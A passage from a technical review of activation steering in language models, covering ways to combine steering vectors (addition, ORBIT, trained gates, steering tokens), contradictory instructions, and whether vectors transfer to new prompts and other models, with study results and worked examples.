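and its output makes the model repeat itself. With either vector alone, the output is 0. With both, it is 4. A developer who tested each vector separately would have no warning. This is the harmful counterpart of the superadditivity that Bigoulaeva and colleagues found between layers.

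### Adding vectors at separate layers

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early attempt to combine vectors by addition was largely unsuccessful. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues summed the vectors for several abstract, safety-related concepts and added the sum at one place in the model, but the behaviours interfered with one another.

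Because of that result, Stolfo and colleagues added each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone. In Phi-3 Mini, they combined a format instruction with a length instruction, and a lowercase instruction with an instruction to avoid a word. Steering improved compliance with both instructions in each pair. This shows that two vectors can work together, but it was a small experiment on one model. Higher compliance with each instruction also doesn't show how many answers followed both. If 60% of answers are lowercase and 60% avoid the forbidden word, the share that does both could be from 20% to 60%.

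In September 2026, Kang and colleagues tested separate layers more thoroughly, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion. They combined language with conciseness, among other pairings. They extracted the conciseness vector from 540 prompts with and without phrases such as "Be concise". They extracted the language vectors without written instructions, by comparing activations on English text with those on text in nine other languages.

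For each vector, the researchers tried four layers and five strengths. The language vector worked best at the earliest of the four layers, and the conciseness vector worked best or nearly best at the next one. In the 8B Llama model, these were layers 6 and 14 of 32. The researchers then added both vectors in the same run and scored the answers on language, relevance and how much shorter they were than the unsteered answers. They combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, as AxBench does.

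The combination's average score was generally below that of a prompt asking for a brief answer in the target language. Results also varied a lot between languages. The 8B Llama model did worst and the 14B Qwen model did best. The scoring can be lenient, as one answer that Kang and colleagues list as a success shows. The question asked how vaccines protect individuals and communities, and what herd immunity is. The steered model wrote in German that vaccines protect against infection, and that no infection means no illness and no pain. The answer is short and in German, but it has several grammatical errors and doesn't mention herd immunity.

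#### Does it help if the vectors are perpendicular?

Kang and colleagues report preliminary support for the idea that vectors may need to be nearly perpendicular to combine well. The cosine between the language and conciseness vectors was close to zero in most layers and slightly positive in late ones. Another pair of attributes, whose vectors overlapped less consistently, combined more successfully.

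The evidence that this overlap causes interference is weak. The overlap appears in late layers, but the researchers added the vectors in early and middle layers, where there was little overlap. The two effects could still interfere in later layers, but that would depend on what the layers in between do, which cosine similarity doesn't measure. The overlap was also larger for languages that need more tokens to write the same text, so it may partly reflect length rather than a shared representation of the two instructions. The number of tokens also affects the score, because a concise answer in such a language may still contain many tokens and appear less concise.

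The developer doesn't need the correction from the worked example when the vectors are perpendicular, but the instructions still might not work together. This study's results suggest as much, since the language and conciseness vectors were nearly perpendicular and their combination still did worse than a prompt.

### Rotating the activation instead of adding to it

Ghasemi and colleagues attribute the failures of addition to overlap between the vectors and to large differences in their lengths, which can let the longest vector dominate the sum. Among their vectors for personality traits, the longest was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest at one layer. Their method, ORBIT, rotates part of the activation towards all the requested attributes at once without changing its length.

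ORBIT first gives each attribute $k$ a plane. One axis, $b_k$, is the mean difference scaled to length 1, and the other is the main direction in which the individual differences vary. The planes of all requested attributes together span a subspace. ORBIT splits each activation into a part inside that subspace, $h_{\text{in}}$, and a perpendicular part, $h_\perp$, which it leaves alone. It then gives each attribute a weight according to how strongly the activation points away from it:

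$$g_k = \max(0,\, -h \cdot b_k), \qquad r = \sum_k g_k\, b_k, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = \lVert h_{\text{in}} \rVert\, \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert} + h_\perp$$

Suppose two attributes have perpendicular axes and $h_{\text{in}}$ is (−3, −4) along them. The weights are 3 and 4, so $r$ is (3, 4), and the new activation is also (3, 4) along these axes. The activation originally pointed away from both attributes and now points towards both, but its length inside the subspace is still 5. Because this length is fixed, the overshoot in the worked case can't occur. "Orthogonal" in the method's full name refers to the part of the activation that ORBIT doesn't change, so the attributes can still overlap.

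If all the weights are zero, ORBIT leaves the activation unchanged. It therefore treats an activation that extends only 0.1 towards an attribute as sufficient, while Stolfo and colleagues would raise it to the target value. Correcting only one attribute may also erase another. For example, the published pseudocode turns an $h_{\text{in}}$ of (−3, 4) into (5, 0), which removes the attribute that was already there. Elsewhere, Ghasemi and colleagues say that the rotation may be confined to one attribute's plane, which would avoid this.

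ORBIT was tested on five conversational tones (expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise). GPT-4o-mini scored each requested tone from 0 to 10, and the table gives the average scores for all pairs and triples.

| Model | Pairs: unsteered | Pairs: addition | Pairs: ORBIT | Triples: unsteered | Triples: addition | Triples: ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 |
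| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.07 | 6.00 | 6.44 | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.98 | 5.67 | 6.09 | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 |

ORBIT beat addition for pairs of tones in all three models but was slightly behind for triples in two of them, so the claim that it "consistently outperforms baselines" is too strong. However, its improvements were more evenly spread. On a measure that is positive only if every requested tone improves, ORBIT scored between 0.02 and 0.59 for triples, while addition scored slightly below zero in all three models. ORBIT's lead was much larger for personality traits such as humour and empathy. For pairs of traits in Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 4.03 and addition scored 2.50.

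ORBIT's results may not be due to rotation alone. Rotation had a limited effect by itself when the activation had little to do with the requested attributes, so the best version of ORBIT also adds a small vector afterwards. ORBIT also acts at every layer, while Ghasemi and colleagues say that addition is practical at only a few. The main comparison doesn't include a written prompt, so it doesn't show whether a developer would do better by simply asking for a concise and cautious answer.

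### Gates that respond to the context

A different remedy keeps the addition but lets the strength of each vector depend on the activation. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, extract an ordinary mean-difference direction $d_l^{(k)}$ for each attribute $k$ at every layer $l$ and then train a small gate to compute its strength:

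$$\alpha_l^{(k)} = w_l^{(k)} \cdot h_l + b_l^{(k)}, \qquad h_l \leftarrow h_l + \sum_k \alpha_l^{(k)} d_l^{(k)}$$

Stolfo and colleagues' formula, $c = z - x \cdot u$, is a gate of this form with $w = -u$ and $b = z$. A trained gate can respond to other parts of the activation too, including changes that another vector has made. A gate can also produce a negative strength, which temporarily steers the model away from the gate's attribute.

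The researchers first trained a gate for each attribute separately to make example answers with that attribute more probable. They used a penalty to keep the strengths near the constant value that had worked best, because the gates might otherwise have had little effect. They then continued training the gates for each combination together, with all the vectors active, on example answers that showed every requested attribute. They kept the model and the vectors' directions fixed.

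The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and 126 pairs, each combining one of nine languages with one of 14 behaviours, such as being formal, funny or serious. The score is the harmonic mean of success on the language, success on the behaviour and, where those measures don't already cover it, relevance.

| Method | Average score for pairs |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
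| One gate trained while the other stays fixed | 78.3 |
| Written prompt | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Constant strength | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |

Gates trained together beat the written prompt by 10 points, and they scored at least 80 on triples in every model. In this independent test, ORBIT did slightly worse than plain addition. The constant-strength test put addition at a slight disadvantage because it added both vectors at every layer with the same strength, whereas Kang and colleagues chose one layer for each vector.

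The results also suggest that the main difficulty is how the vectors' effects interact in the model, rather than overlap between their directions. Gurgurov and colleagues reach the same conclusion. The directions had low cosine similarity, so solving the equations in the worked case would have changed the strengths very little. Yet training the gates together changed the strengths a lot. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average product of the two gates' strengths rose from 0.08 to 0.46, and the share of cases in which both had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%. Such large changes shouldn't have been necessary if overlap had been the main problem.

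They also report that less of the vectors' combined strength cancels out after joint training. Their evidence is that the length of the summed vector, divided by the sum of the two separate lengths, rose from 0.77 to 0.79. But this ratio is already 0.71 for two perpendicular vectors of equal length, and 0.79 if one is three times as long as the other. The increase could just mean that the gates' strengths became less equal.

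Tests of general knowledge also suggest that the vectors interact. Averaged over two Llama models and four sets of questions, accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one constant vector and 41.6% with two. One vector lowered accuracy by about 8 points and two lowered it by 29, so the second seems to have done much more damage than the first. With jointly trained gates, accuracy for pairs was 63.9%, which is much better than with constant steering but still 7 points lower than without steering.

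The best results require training for each combination, which is a drawback for a library. A developer could store 25 directions and 25 separate gates, but would have to train gates for up to 300 pairs to get the full benefit. Separately trained gates avoid this extra training but scored below the written prompt. Most of the behaviours involved style or safety, so it is unclear how well the method would handle a combination like lowercase and JSON.

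### Steering tokens

Activation vectors bypass the input, where a model normally receives instructions. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) keeps instructions in the input but replaces their words with steering tokens. A steering token is a trained input embedding, the list of numbers that begins the residual stream at one position. The developer puts it after the base query, where "Answer in French" would otherwise go, and the model's attention heads process it like any other token.

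#### Training a token for one behaviour

The researchers use self-distillation, in which the same frozen model plays two parts. As the teacher, it receives the query $x$ with the written instruction $I_b$. As the student, it receives the query with the steering token $e_b$. Training adjusts only the token, so that the student's predictions match the teacher's at each position of an example answer $y$:

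$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = T^2\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x, I_b)\;\big\|\;P_{\text{student}}(y \mid x, e_b)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The researchers divide all token scores by a temperature $T$ of 10 before turning them into probabilities. A token that scores 10 points higher than another would normally be about 22,000 times as likely, but at this temperature it is only 2.7 times as likely. The student therefore has to learn how the teacher ranks unlikely tokens as well as which token it ranks first.

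Each token starts as the average of the embeddings of the words in its instruction. Training uses 50,000 prompts per behaviour, and ten phrasings of each instruction so that the token doesn't depend on one wording. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote the example answers.

On single behaviours, the tokens did about as well as written instructions. In Qwen3-8B, the tokens succeeded 92.0% of the time and the instructions 91.7%. In Llama3-8B, the figures were 91.1% and 90.4%. This is a big improvement on the instruction vectors that Stolfo and colleagues tested, which provided at most about two fifths of the benefit of the written instruction. However, producing the tokens takes far more computation than averaging activations.

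#### Training a token for "and"

Two steering tokens in a row don't combine reliably, so Radevski and colleagues train another token, $e_{\text{and}}$, to put between them. The teacher now receives two written instructions, and the student receives the query followed by $e_{b_i}, e_{\text{and}}, e_{b_j}$. Because the behaviour tokens stay frozen, training can't improve any one of them, and $e_{\text{and}}$ has to learn something that helps many different pairs.

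A second term in the loss discourages it from imitating a behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} + \lambda \sum_b \cos(e_{\text{and}}, e_b)^2$$

The sum covers the behaviours used in this stage of training and is smallest when the composition token is perpendicular to all of them. The weight $\lambda$ is normally 0.5. This term doesn't make the behaviours perpendicular to one another, so adding a new behaviour doesn't require changing the old ones.

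The composition token was not close to any word in the vocabulary. Its nearest neighbours had cosine similarities of only about 0.1, whereas the token for French was closest to the word "French", at roughly 0.5. Using the word "and" in place of the composition token worked much less well, so the token is not just equivalent to "and".

In Qwen3-4B, the perpendicularity term raised accuracy on new pairs from 55.2% to 70.8% when the composition token started from the embedding of "and". When the token started from zero, as it normally does, the benefit was much less clear. Accuracy was 67.6% with $\lambda = 0$, 65.0% with 0.25, 69.1% with 0.5 and 63.9% with 1. These differences look more like noise between training runs than a steady effect of the term.

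#### Pairs and triples

The behaviours cover five languages, four word ranges, three kinds of capitalisation and answers of one to five sentences. Radevski and colleagues count 15, although the list has 17 if each number of sentences counts separately. They trained the composition token without German, title case, 70–90 words or three sentences. A combination is "unseen" if it includes at least one of these. The withheld behaviours still had their own trained tokens, so the test is whether the composition token works with behaviour tokens it was not trained with, not whether the model can follow an instruction without training.

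A program checked whether each answer satisfied all the requested behaviours. The researchers used 1,000 prompts per combination and averaged the results over every order of the tokens or instructions. The composition token had learned only from pairs, so it had not been trained on any triples. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Pairs, seen | Pairs, unseen | Triples, seen | Triples, unseen |
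|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Steering tokens with composition token | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| Both together | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% |
| Steering tokens with the word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 47.1% |
| Steering tokens alone | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| Merged adapters | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |
| Activation steering | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

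For seen behaviours, the composition token almost eliminates interference. Single tokens for these behaviours succeeded 94.7% of the time, so if failures were independent, pairs would succeed 89.7% of the time and triples 84.9%. The actual rates were very close to these, at 90.9% and 83.1%. Without the composition token, the actual rates were far below the predicted ones.

Written instructions also did much worse on the unseen combinations, although they involve no training of this kind. The withheld behaviours are therefore harder, so a failure to generalise can't explain the whole drop from seen to unseen combinations. It is better to compare methods on the same combinations, where the tokens lead by about 5 points. In Qwen3-14B, much of the gain came from combinations with title case, so the advantage may not extend to most other instructions.

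#### The weaker alternatives

Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. Radevski and colleagues trained an adapter for each behaviour on the same examples, then merged the adapters by randomly dropping some of the changes, scaling up the rest and averaging. The merged adapters worked fairly well on seen pairs of behaviours but poorly on unseen triples. Because the adapters weren't trained in combination, the fairest comparison is with the steering tokens alone, which did about equally well on seen combinations and much better on unseen ones.

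The activation-steering result is weak evidence of how well vectors can combine. The researchers summed the vectors at layer 10 and multiplied each by 3, settings they had chosen on single behaviours. The output was mostly broken, with an average quality of 1.1 out of 5. On the same model, the best lowercase vector that Cai and colleagues tested succeeded 89.5% of the time. Giving each vector its own layer and strength would probably do much better than 1.6%, though there is no evidence that it would reach 90%.

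#### Order, other models and four behaviours

A library's instructions should work equally well in any order, whether the developer asks for French first or lowercase first. Radevski and colleagues measure this with "order variance", the largest difference in accuracy between two orders of the same combination, averaged over combinations. For triples in Qwen3-8B, it was 25.5 points with the composition token, 18.1 with written instructions and 15.2 with both together. Another table in the study gives 21.2, 15.1 and 12.4 for the same model. In both tables, accuracy depends more on order with the tokens than with written instructions. Without the composition token, order variance was 55.8 points.

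The tokens outperformed written instructions mainly in the Qwen models. On unseen triples, they were ahead by 5 to 7 points in the three Qwen3 models and by 3 points in SmolLM3-3B. They were about level in the two Llama models and slightly behind in OLMo-7B and Gemma3-4B. A Qwen model wrote the training answers, which may have suited the other Qwen models better.

Using the tokens together with the written instructions was more dependable. It beat the instructions alone on unseen pairs and triples in all eight models, and raised accuracy on unseen triples in Llama3-8B from 40.2% to 52.9%. As with instruction vectors, it seems safer to use the tokens to reinforce a written instruction than to replace it.

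The researchers also trained a JSON token for Qwen3-14B and combined it with three other behaviours at a time. Accuracy with the tokens fell from 76.3% for three behaviours to 53.5% for four, while accuracy with written instructions fell only from 70.6% to 64.4%. The tokens went from leading by 6 points to trailing by 11, though Radevski and colleagues call their drop "contained". The tokens' order variance rose to 60 points. With tokens and instructions together, accuracy was 67.5%.

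### Instructions that contradict each other

Stolfo and colleagues expect problems when two instructions conflict. In the worked case, if the vectors are exactly opposite ($u_2 = -u_1$), the equations become $a - b = 5$ and $b - a = 5$, which have no solution. If the vectors are nearly opposite, a solution exists but is impractical. With a cosine of −0.9, raising both projections by 5 requires $a = b = 50$.

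However, the angle between two vectors is a poor guide to whether their instructions are compatible. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" partly oppose each other, but a text can easily be both. Vectors for incompatible instructions can also point in similar directions. Kang and colleagues found cosines of about 0.6 to 1 between the vectors for different languages in early layers, where language steering worked best. Suppose the German and French vectors have a cosine of 0.6. The equations then give a coefficient of 3.125 for each, which raises both projections by exactly 5, even though no answer can be entirely in German and entirely in French.

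Training can't reconcile contradictory instructions either. Gates are trained on example answers that show all the requested attributes, and no such answers exist for a contradictory pair. A composition token is trained to imitate a model given both instructions in writing, and that model can't follow both. Radevski and colleagues avoided the issue by pairing behaviours only across categories, so they never asked for two languages at once.

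A developer can specify in a written prompt which instruction takes priority, or ask for a German summary of a French answer. Two constant vectors can't express such a relation between instructions. The software around the library would need a record of which entries exclude each other, and would need to choose between them before steering the model.

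## Does a vector carry over to new prompts and other models?

A developer extracts a vector for "answer in lowercase" from a few hundred prompts on one version of one model. The vector is worth storing only if it also works on other prompts. It would be more useful if it worked on the model's next version, and more useful still if it worked on another company's model. We should expect transfer to get harder in that order, because a new prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, post-training adjusts them, and an unrelated model got its weights from a separate training run.

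The most detailed evidence on new prompts comes from work on broad traits, such as a preference for immediate rewards, rather than output constraints. It is still relevant because the researchers built their vectors from mean differences too and measured the effect on each prompt separately.

### An average effect can hide reversals

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested 40 sets of questions, most of them about a model's personality and attitudes, on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Each question had two possible answers, one of which matched the behaviour of interest. The researchers appended each answer's letter to the question, recorded the residual stream at that letter, and averaged the differences between the recordings for matching and non-matching answers.

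They then added the vector to new questions and measured how strongly the model preferred the matching answer $y_+$ to the other answer $y_-$:

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-)$$

They repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results, and called its slope "steerability". A negative slope means adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

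The slopes varied widely between questions about the same behaviour, and some were negative for every behaviour. For several behaviours, the vector pushed the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. A vector with no effect could also produce that figure, since small random changes would go the wrong way about half the time. But for some behaviours the slopes formed two clusters, one below zero, which looks more like a vector that works on one kind of question and has the opposite effect on another.

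The answer letters caused some of this variation. One vector worked better when the answer matching the behaviour was "B", and another when it was "A". This happened even though Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, which should have cancelled out the effect of the letters in the average. The bias explained much of the variation for some behaviours and little for others.

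Instruction pairs contain no answer letters, so they avoid this problem, but they could have similar ones. A JSON vector might work well on requests for lists and badly on requests for stories, and a success rate averaged over both would hide the difference. Constraints can also backfire on average, as happened in the attempts to make Qwen3-8B end its answers with a question.

### When the rest of the prompt changes

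A stored vector will also be used with system messages and user requests that the developer did not anticipate when extracting it. To simulate this, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system message or before the question. They then steered with vectors extracted under different instructions or none.

Behaviours that were easy to steer in the original setting were mostly easy to steer in the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. This is encouraging, but a rank correlation only compares the order of the behaviours, so it would be 1 even if every vector lost half its effect. Behaviours that no vector could steer in either setting also raise the correlation. On average, the vectors had less effect in the new settings, particularly in Qwen.

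Tan and colleagues measured how much of the effect survived by dividing the steerability of the transferred vector by that of a vector extracted in the new setting. This ratio tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings. The relationship was weak, with correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen between the gap in behaviour and the ratio. They note that it is still inconvenient, because developers mostly want to steer a model towards things it would not otherwise do.

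These tests also provide evidence about the linear representation hypothesis, which is that the same direction represents a concept everywhere. A vector that works on prompts like those it came from is evidence only of local linearity, because any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region. A library needs the same direction to represent a concept at least across the range of prompts its users will write.

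### How a mean difference can mislead

Suppose adding an instruction to four queries shifts the model's activation by (5, 0), (5, 0), (−4, 3) and (−4, −3). Each shift has a length of 5, but their average, (0.5, 0), has a length of only 0.5.

This vector points in the right direction for the first two queries but is ten times too short. Multiplying it by ten gives (5, 0), which is exactly right for those two but points away from what the other two need. No strength suits all four. More data wouldn't help if new queries fall into the same groups, because the average would stay the same.

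The short average is a sign that the shifts have cancelled out. Stolfo and colleagues divide the vector by its length, so a developer who saves only the result can't check how short the average was.

Steering could still work for both queries when their shifts disagree, if the part the shifts share produces the behaviour. If the shifts were (1, 5) and (1, −5), their average would be (1, 0), which is also much shorter than either shift and nearly perpendicular to both. But both shifts have a component of 1 in that direction, so the average keeps something the queries share.

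### Which geometric properties predict failure?

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a short paper by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), tested whether such disagreement explains unreliable steering. So did Braun's linked master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Both use Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the behaviours that Tan and colleagues studied. For each behaviour, Braun extracted a vector at layer 13 from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. On about a third of the test questions, the vector moved the model in the wrong direction, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% between behaviours.

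The first predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences $\Delta_i$ and the resulting vector $s$:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot s}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\, \lVert s \rVert}$$

In the example with four queries, the cosines are 1, 1, −0.8 and −0.8, so the agreement is 0.1. Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement correlated with a larger average effect and fewer reversals. Braun reports that both correlations are statistically significant.

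The lengths of the differences roughly indicate how much agreement varied. On average, the differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour have the same length, agreement is the inverse of this ratio, so it would be roughly 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least. Even for the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference would be about 60 degrees away from the vector.

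For the six most steerable behaviours, the share of reversals was between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on the type of prompt used to extract the vector. For the six least steerable, it was around half, and some types of prompt produced vectors whose average effect was negative.

Braun also checked whether variation in the differences' lengths could be the problem, since one fixed strength can't suit differences of very different lengths. Relative to their average, the lengths varied about as much for steerable behaviours as for unsteerable ones, so the problem seems to come mainly from the differences' directions.

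#### Overlap along the steering direction

The second predictor is how well the vector's own direction separates the two groups of activations. Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two group averages and calculated the discriminability index

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the projected groups and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4. For bell-shaped groups, only about 2% of activations would then lie on the wrong side of the midpoint. With standard deviations of 2, $d'$ is 1 and about 31% would be on the wrong side. In that case, an activation's position on the line says little about the behaviour, so moving it along the line may not change the behaviour much.

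This index also correlated significantly with the average effect and the share of reversals. But it correlated with directional agreement too, so it isn't independent evidence. Braun acknowledges that neither measure has been shown to cause reliable steering. Both could result from the model representing the behaviour in one consistent direction.

The thesis also claims that the separation between the groups predicts reliability whichever linear direction it is measured along. To test this, Braun trained two kinds of linear classifier on 500 activations from each group and measured how well they separated those same activations. This is a weak test because each activation has 4,096 numbers, and with that many dimensions a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if the labels are random. Separation along one of the classifier directions also did not correlate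 significantly with separation along the steering direction. The claim is better supported for the steering direction itself.

#### Does higher agreement make a vector better?

Braun compared seven types of extraction prompt, which combined up to three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Prompts with instructions or examples produced differences that agreed more closely, but the vectors were about as unreliable as before. Between 29% and 43% of test questions moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt. This suggests that low agreement may not have caused the failures.

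The vectors from different types of prompt also pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but they succeeded and failed on much the same behaviours. Braun concludes that the reliability of a vector depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour, and that better extraction prompts can't fix a poor representation. However, all the tests used the same question format, which may have favoured vectors extracted in that format.

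This result limits the use of agreement as a warning sign for instruction vectors. Low agreement is a reason to distrust a vector, but the differences may line up simply because a developer adds the same sentence to every prompt, so high agreement alone doesn't show that the vector works. In Phi-3 Mini, for example, the individual differences for the title vector formed a clear cluster, but the vector had no usable layer.

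Both measures take little compute because they need only the activations that the developer has already saved. But Braun and colleagues tested only one model, on multiple-choice questions, and say that future work should cover other models and formats. A developer could easily test constraints such as lowercase or JSON by calculating the agreement for each of IFEval's instructions and checking whether it predicts which vectors work.

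### From a post-trained model to its base model

Post-training starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. The base and post-trained models should therefore use similar coordinates, so a vector from one has a good chance of working in the other.

Stolfo and colleagues extracted vectors for format instructions from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and added them to the corresponding base models. Both base models then followed the format instructions better, whether or not the prompt included them. A conciseness vector from the instruction-tuned 9B model also shortened the 9B base model's answers, and adding it at higher strengths shortened them more.

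In the 2B model, the transferred vectors worked better than vectors extracted from the base model itself. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may give a model more effective representations of instructions. Another possible reason is that a base model might continue the user's message at the end of the prompt instead of answering it, so its activations there may contain less information about the form of the answer.

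Davidson and colleagues found something similar for task instructions when they extracted function vectors from instructions in post-trained models and added them to the base versions. In three base models, from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2 families, accuracy on bare queries rose substantially and came close to what the same vectors achieved in the post-trained models.

A shared origin doesn't guarantee that a vector will transfer. In the Llama 3.2 models, transferred vectors had little effect or made results slightly worse. Unlike the others, these models were built with distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The 3B base model also already had an effective instruction vector, so a transferred one had less to add. That might explain why it didn't help, but not why it sometimes did harm.

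For maintaining a library, it matters more whether a vector still works after a developer replaces one post-trained version of a model with a newer one. Neither study tested this, since both moved vectors only from post-trained models to base models. Their results make it plausible that vectors would still work after a light round of further training, because the weights would change in a similar way. But a long round could change the representations much more, and the Llama 3.2 results are a reason to check each case.

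### Why coordinates differ between unrelated models

Two unrelated models may have activations of different sizes, and a vector of 4,096 numbers can't be added to a residual stream of 3,072. Matching sizes wouldn't be enough for a vector to carry over, because nothing in training determines which coordinate represents what.

If we rotated a model's entire residual stream and adjusted every component that reads from it or writes to it to match, including the normalisation steps, the model would produce exactly the same answers, but its instruction vectors would point in different directions. There is no reason to expect two separate training runs to arrive at the same rotation, even if the resulting models behave alike.

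Suppose the JSON vector is (3, 4) in model A and (−4, 3) in model B. These are perpendicular, since $3 \times (-4) + 4 \times 3 = 0$. Adding A's vector to B's activation would not move it along B's JSON vector, even though both models represent the instruction equally well.

#### Learning a map between two models

If the two sets of coordinates differ mainly by a rotation or another linear transformation, a developer can estimate it from examples. The developer runs both models on the same texts, saves the activations $a_i$ from A and $b_i$ from B at matching positions, and finds the matrix $W$ and offset $c$ that minimise

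$$\sum_i \lVert W a_i + c - b_i \rVert^2$$

The translated vector is then $Wv$. The offset drops out because a steering vector is a difference between two activations:

$$\big(W(a + v) + c\big) - \big(Wa + c\big) = Wv$$

In the JSON example, suppose the offset is zero and the texts show that (1, 0) in A corresponds to (0, 1) in B, and (0, 1) in A to (−1, 0) in B. These two pairs determine the matrix, which gives

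$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -4 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Neither text had to contain a request for JSON. Once the developer has the map, it can translate every vector in the library.

Fitting a map between real models takes far more data. A map from 4,096 numbers to 3,072 has about 12.6 million entries, and fitting it requires activations from at least 4,096 token positions, preferably many more, which is still not much text. The models may split the text into different tokens, so the developer has to choose positions that correspond, such as the ends of sentences. The developer also has to find a pair of layers that do similar work.

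A more serious problem is that the fit gives most weight to whatever varies most in the texts, which is probably their subject matter. An instruction may account for only a tiny part of the variation, so a map could reconstruct B's activations very accurately on average and still send the JSON vector in the wrong direction. If the activations never vary in the direction of that vector, the data contain no information about where it should go. It therefore makes sense to include many texts with instructions when fitting the map.

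Even a perfect map can't give a model an ability it lacks. For example, mapping the language vectors of Gemma 2 9B to the 2B model would not enable the smaller model to write in a language it can barely produce.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for transferring steering vectors between models. Davidson and colleagues suggest that combining this method with their own result might give a model some of the benefits of post-training without post-training it. Their own experiments only moved vectors between versions of the same model, so this remains a suggestion.

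A convincing test for a library would use constraints, such as lowercase, whose vectors already work in both models when extracted separately. It would compare the translated vector with the target model's own vector, a random vector of the same length, and the written instruction. Accurate reconstruction of activations would not be enough, just as an accurate probe does not show that a model uses what the probe detects.

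### The same behaviours, but not the same vectors

If instructions that are easy to steer in one model are also easy to steer in others, the developer would know which library entries are worth extracting again for a new model, even if the vectors themselves don't carry over.

Tan and colleagues found good evidence that broad traits that are easier to steer in one model tend to be easier to steer in another. They extracted separate vectors from Llama and Qwen, and the rank correlation between the two models' steerability scores was 0.77, or 0.59 when the prompts were changed. They suggest that different models may converge on similar concepts. Another possible explanation is that some of the datasets were poor and produced bad vectors in any model.

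Cai and colleagues found that the five output constraints came in nearly the same order in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with rank correlations of 0.9 or 1 between models. Yet the success rate for a single constraint, such as "one sentence", could be high in one model and low in another. A developer can use the order to decide which constraints to try first, but not to predict whether a library entry will work well enough to use.

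### What does a model update cost?

Extracting a vector again for a new model takes little compute. The developer keeps the prompt pairs, which are ordinary text and work with any model, and runs the new model on them without generating any answers. With about 450 pairs per instruction, the number Stolfo and colleagues used, the model would read at most 22,500 prompts for 25 instructions. Fewer pairs would probably be enough. In Braun's experiments, vectors from 10 pairs of prompts with instructions were nearly identical to those from 500 for most behaviours, which shows that the direction was stable but not that it worked.

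Testing the vectors takes more effort. The best layer and strength may have changed, so the developer has to generate answers at several settings and check them. With ten layers and 50 prompts per layer, 25 instructions require 12,500 answers. Using only 8 prompts, as Stolfo and colleagues did for each format instruction, would reduce the total to 2,000. But if a vector backfires on 10% of prompts, a sample of 8 has a 43% chance of including none of those prompts, compared with about 0.5% for a sample of 50.

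A vector translated from another model needs the same testing as a newly extracted one. For ordinary mean differences, a map between models therefore saves only the extraction step, which takes little compute. A map is more useful for vectors that took a lot of compute to train, or for a model whose own activations yield poor vectors, as with some base models.

After light further training, the developer can test the old vectors at their old settings and re-extract only those that have got worse. After a switch to an unrelated model, it is probably simplest to re-extract them all. A new system message is also a reason to repeat the tests, even if the weights are the same, because the vectors that Tan and colleagues tested generally became weaker when the surrounding instructions changed.

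## What would a library consist of, and what has been built?

A library entry would need to include both the vector, which might be a file of 4,096 numbers, and the information another developer needs to use it: which model it belongs to, where and how strongly to add it, and what kinds of request it works on. The entry should also include the material for making the vector again, because vectors need new tests when the model changes, and some need replacing.

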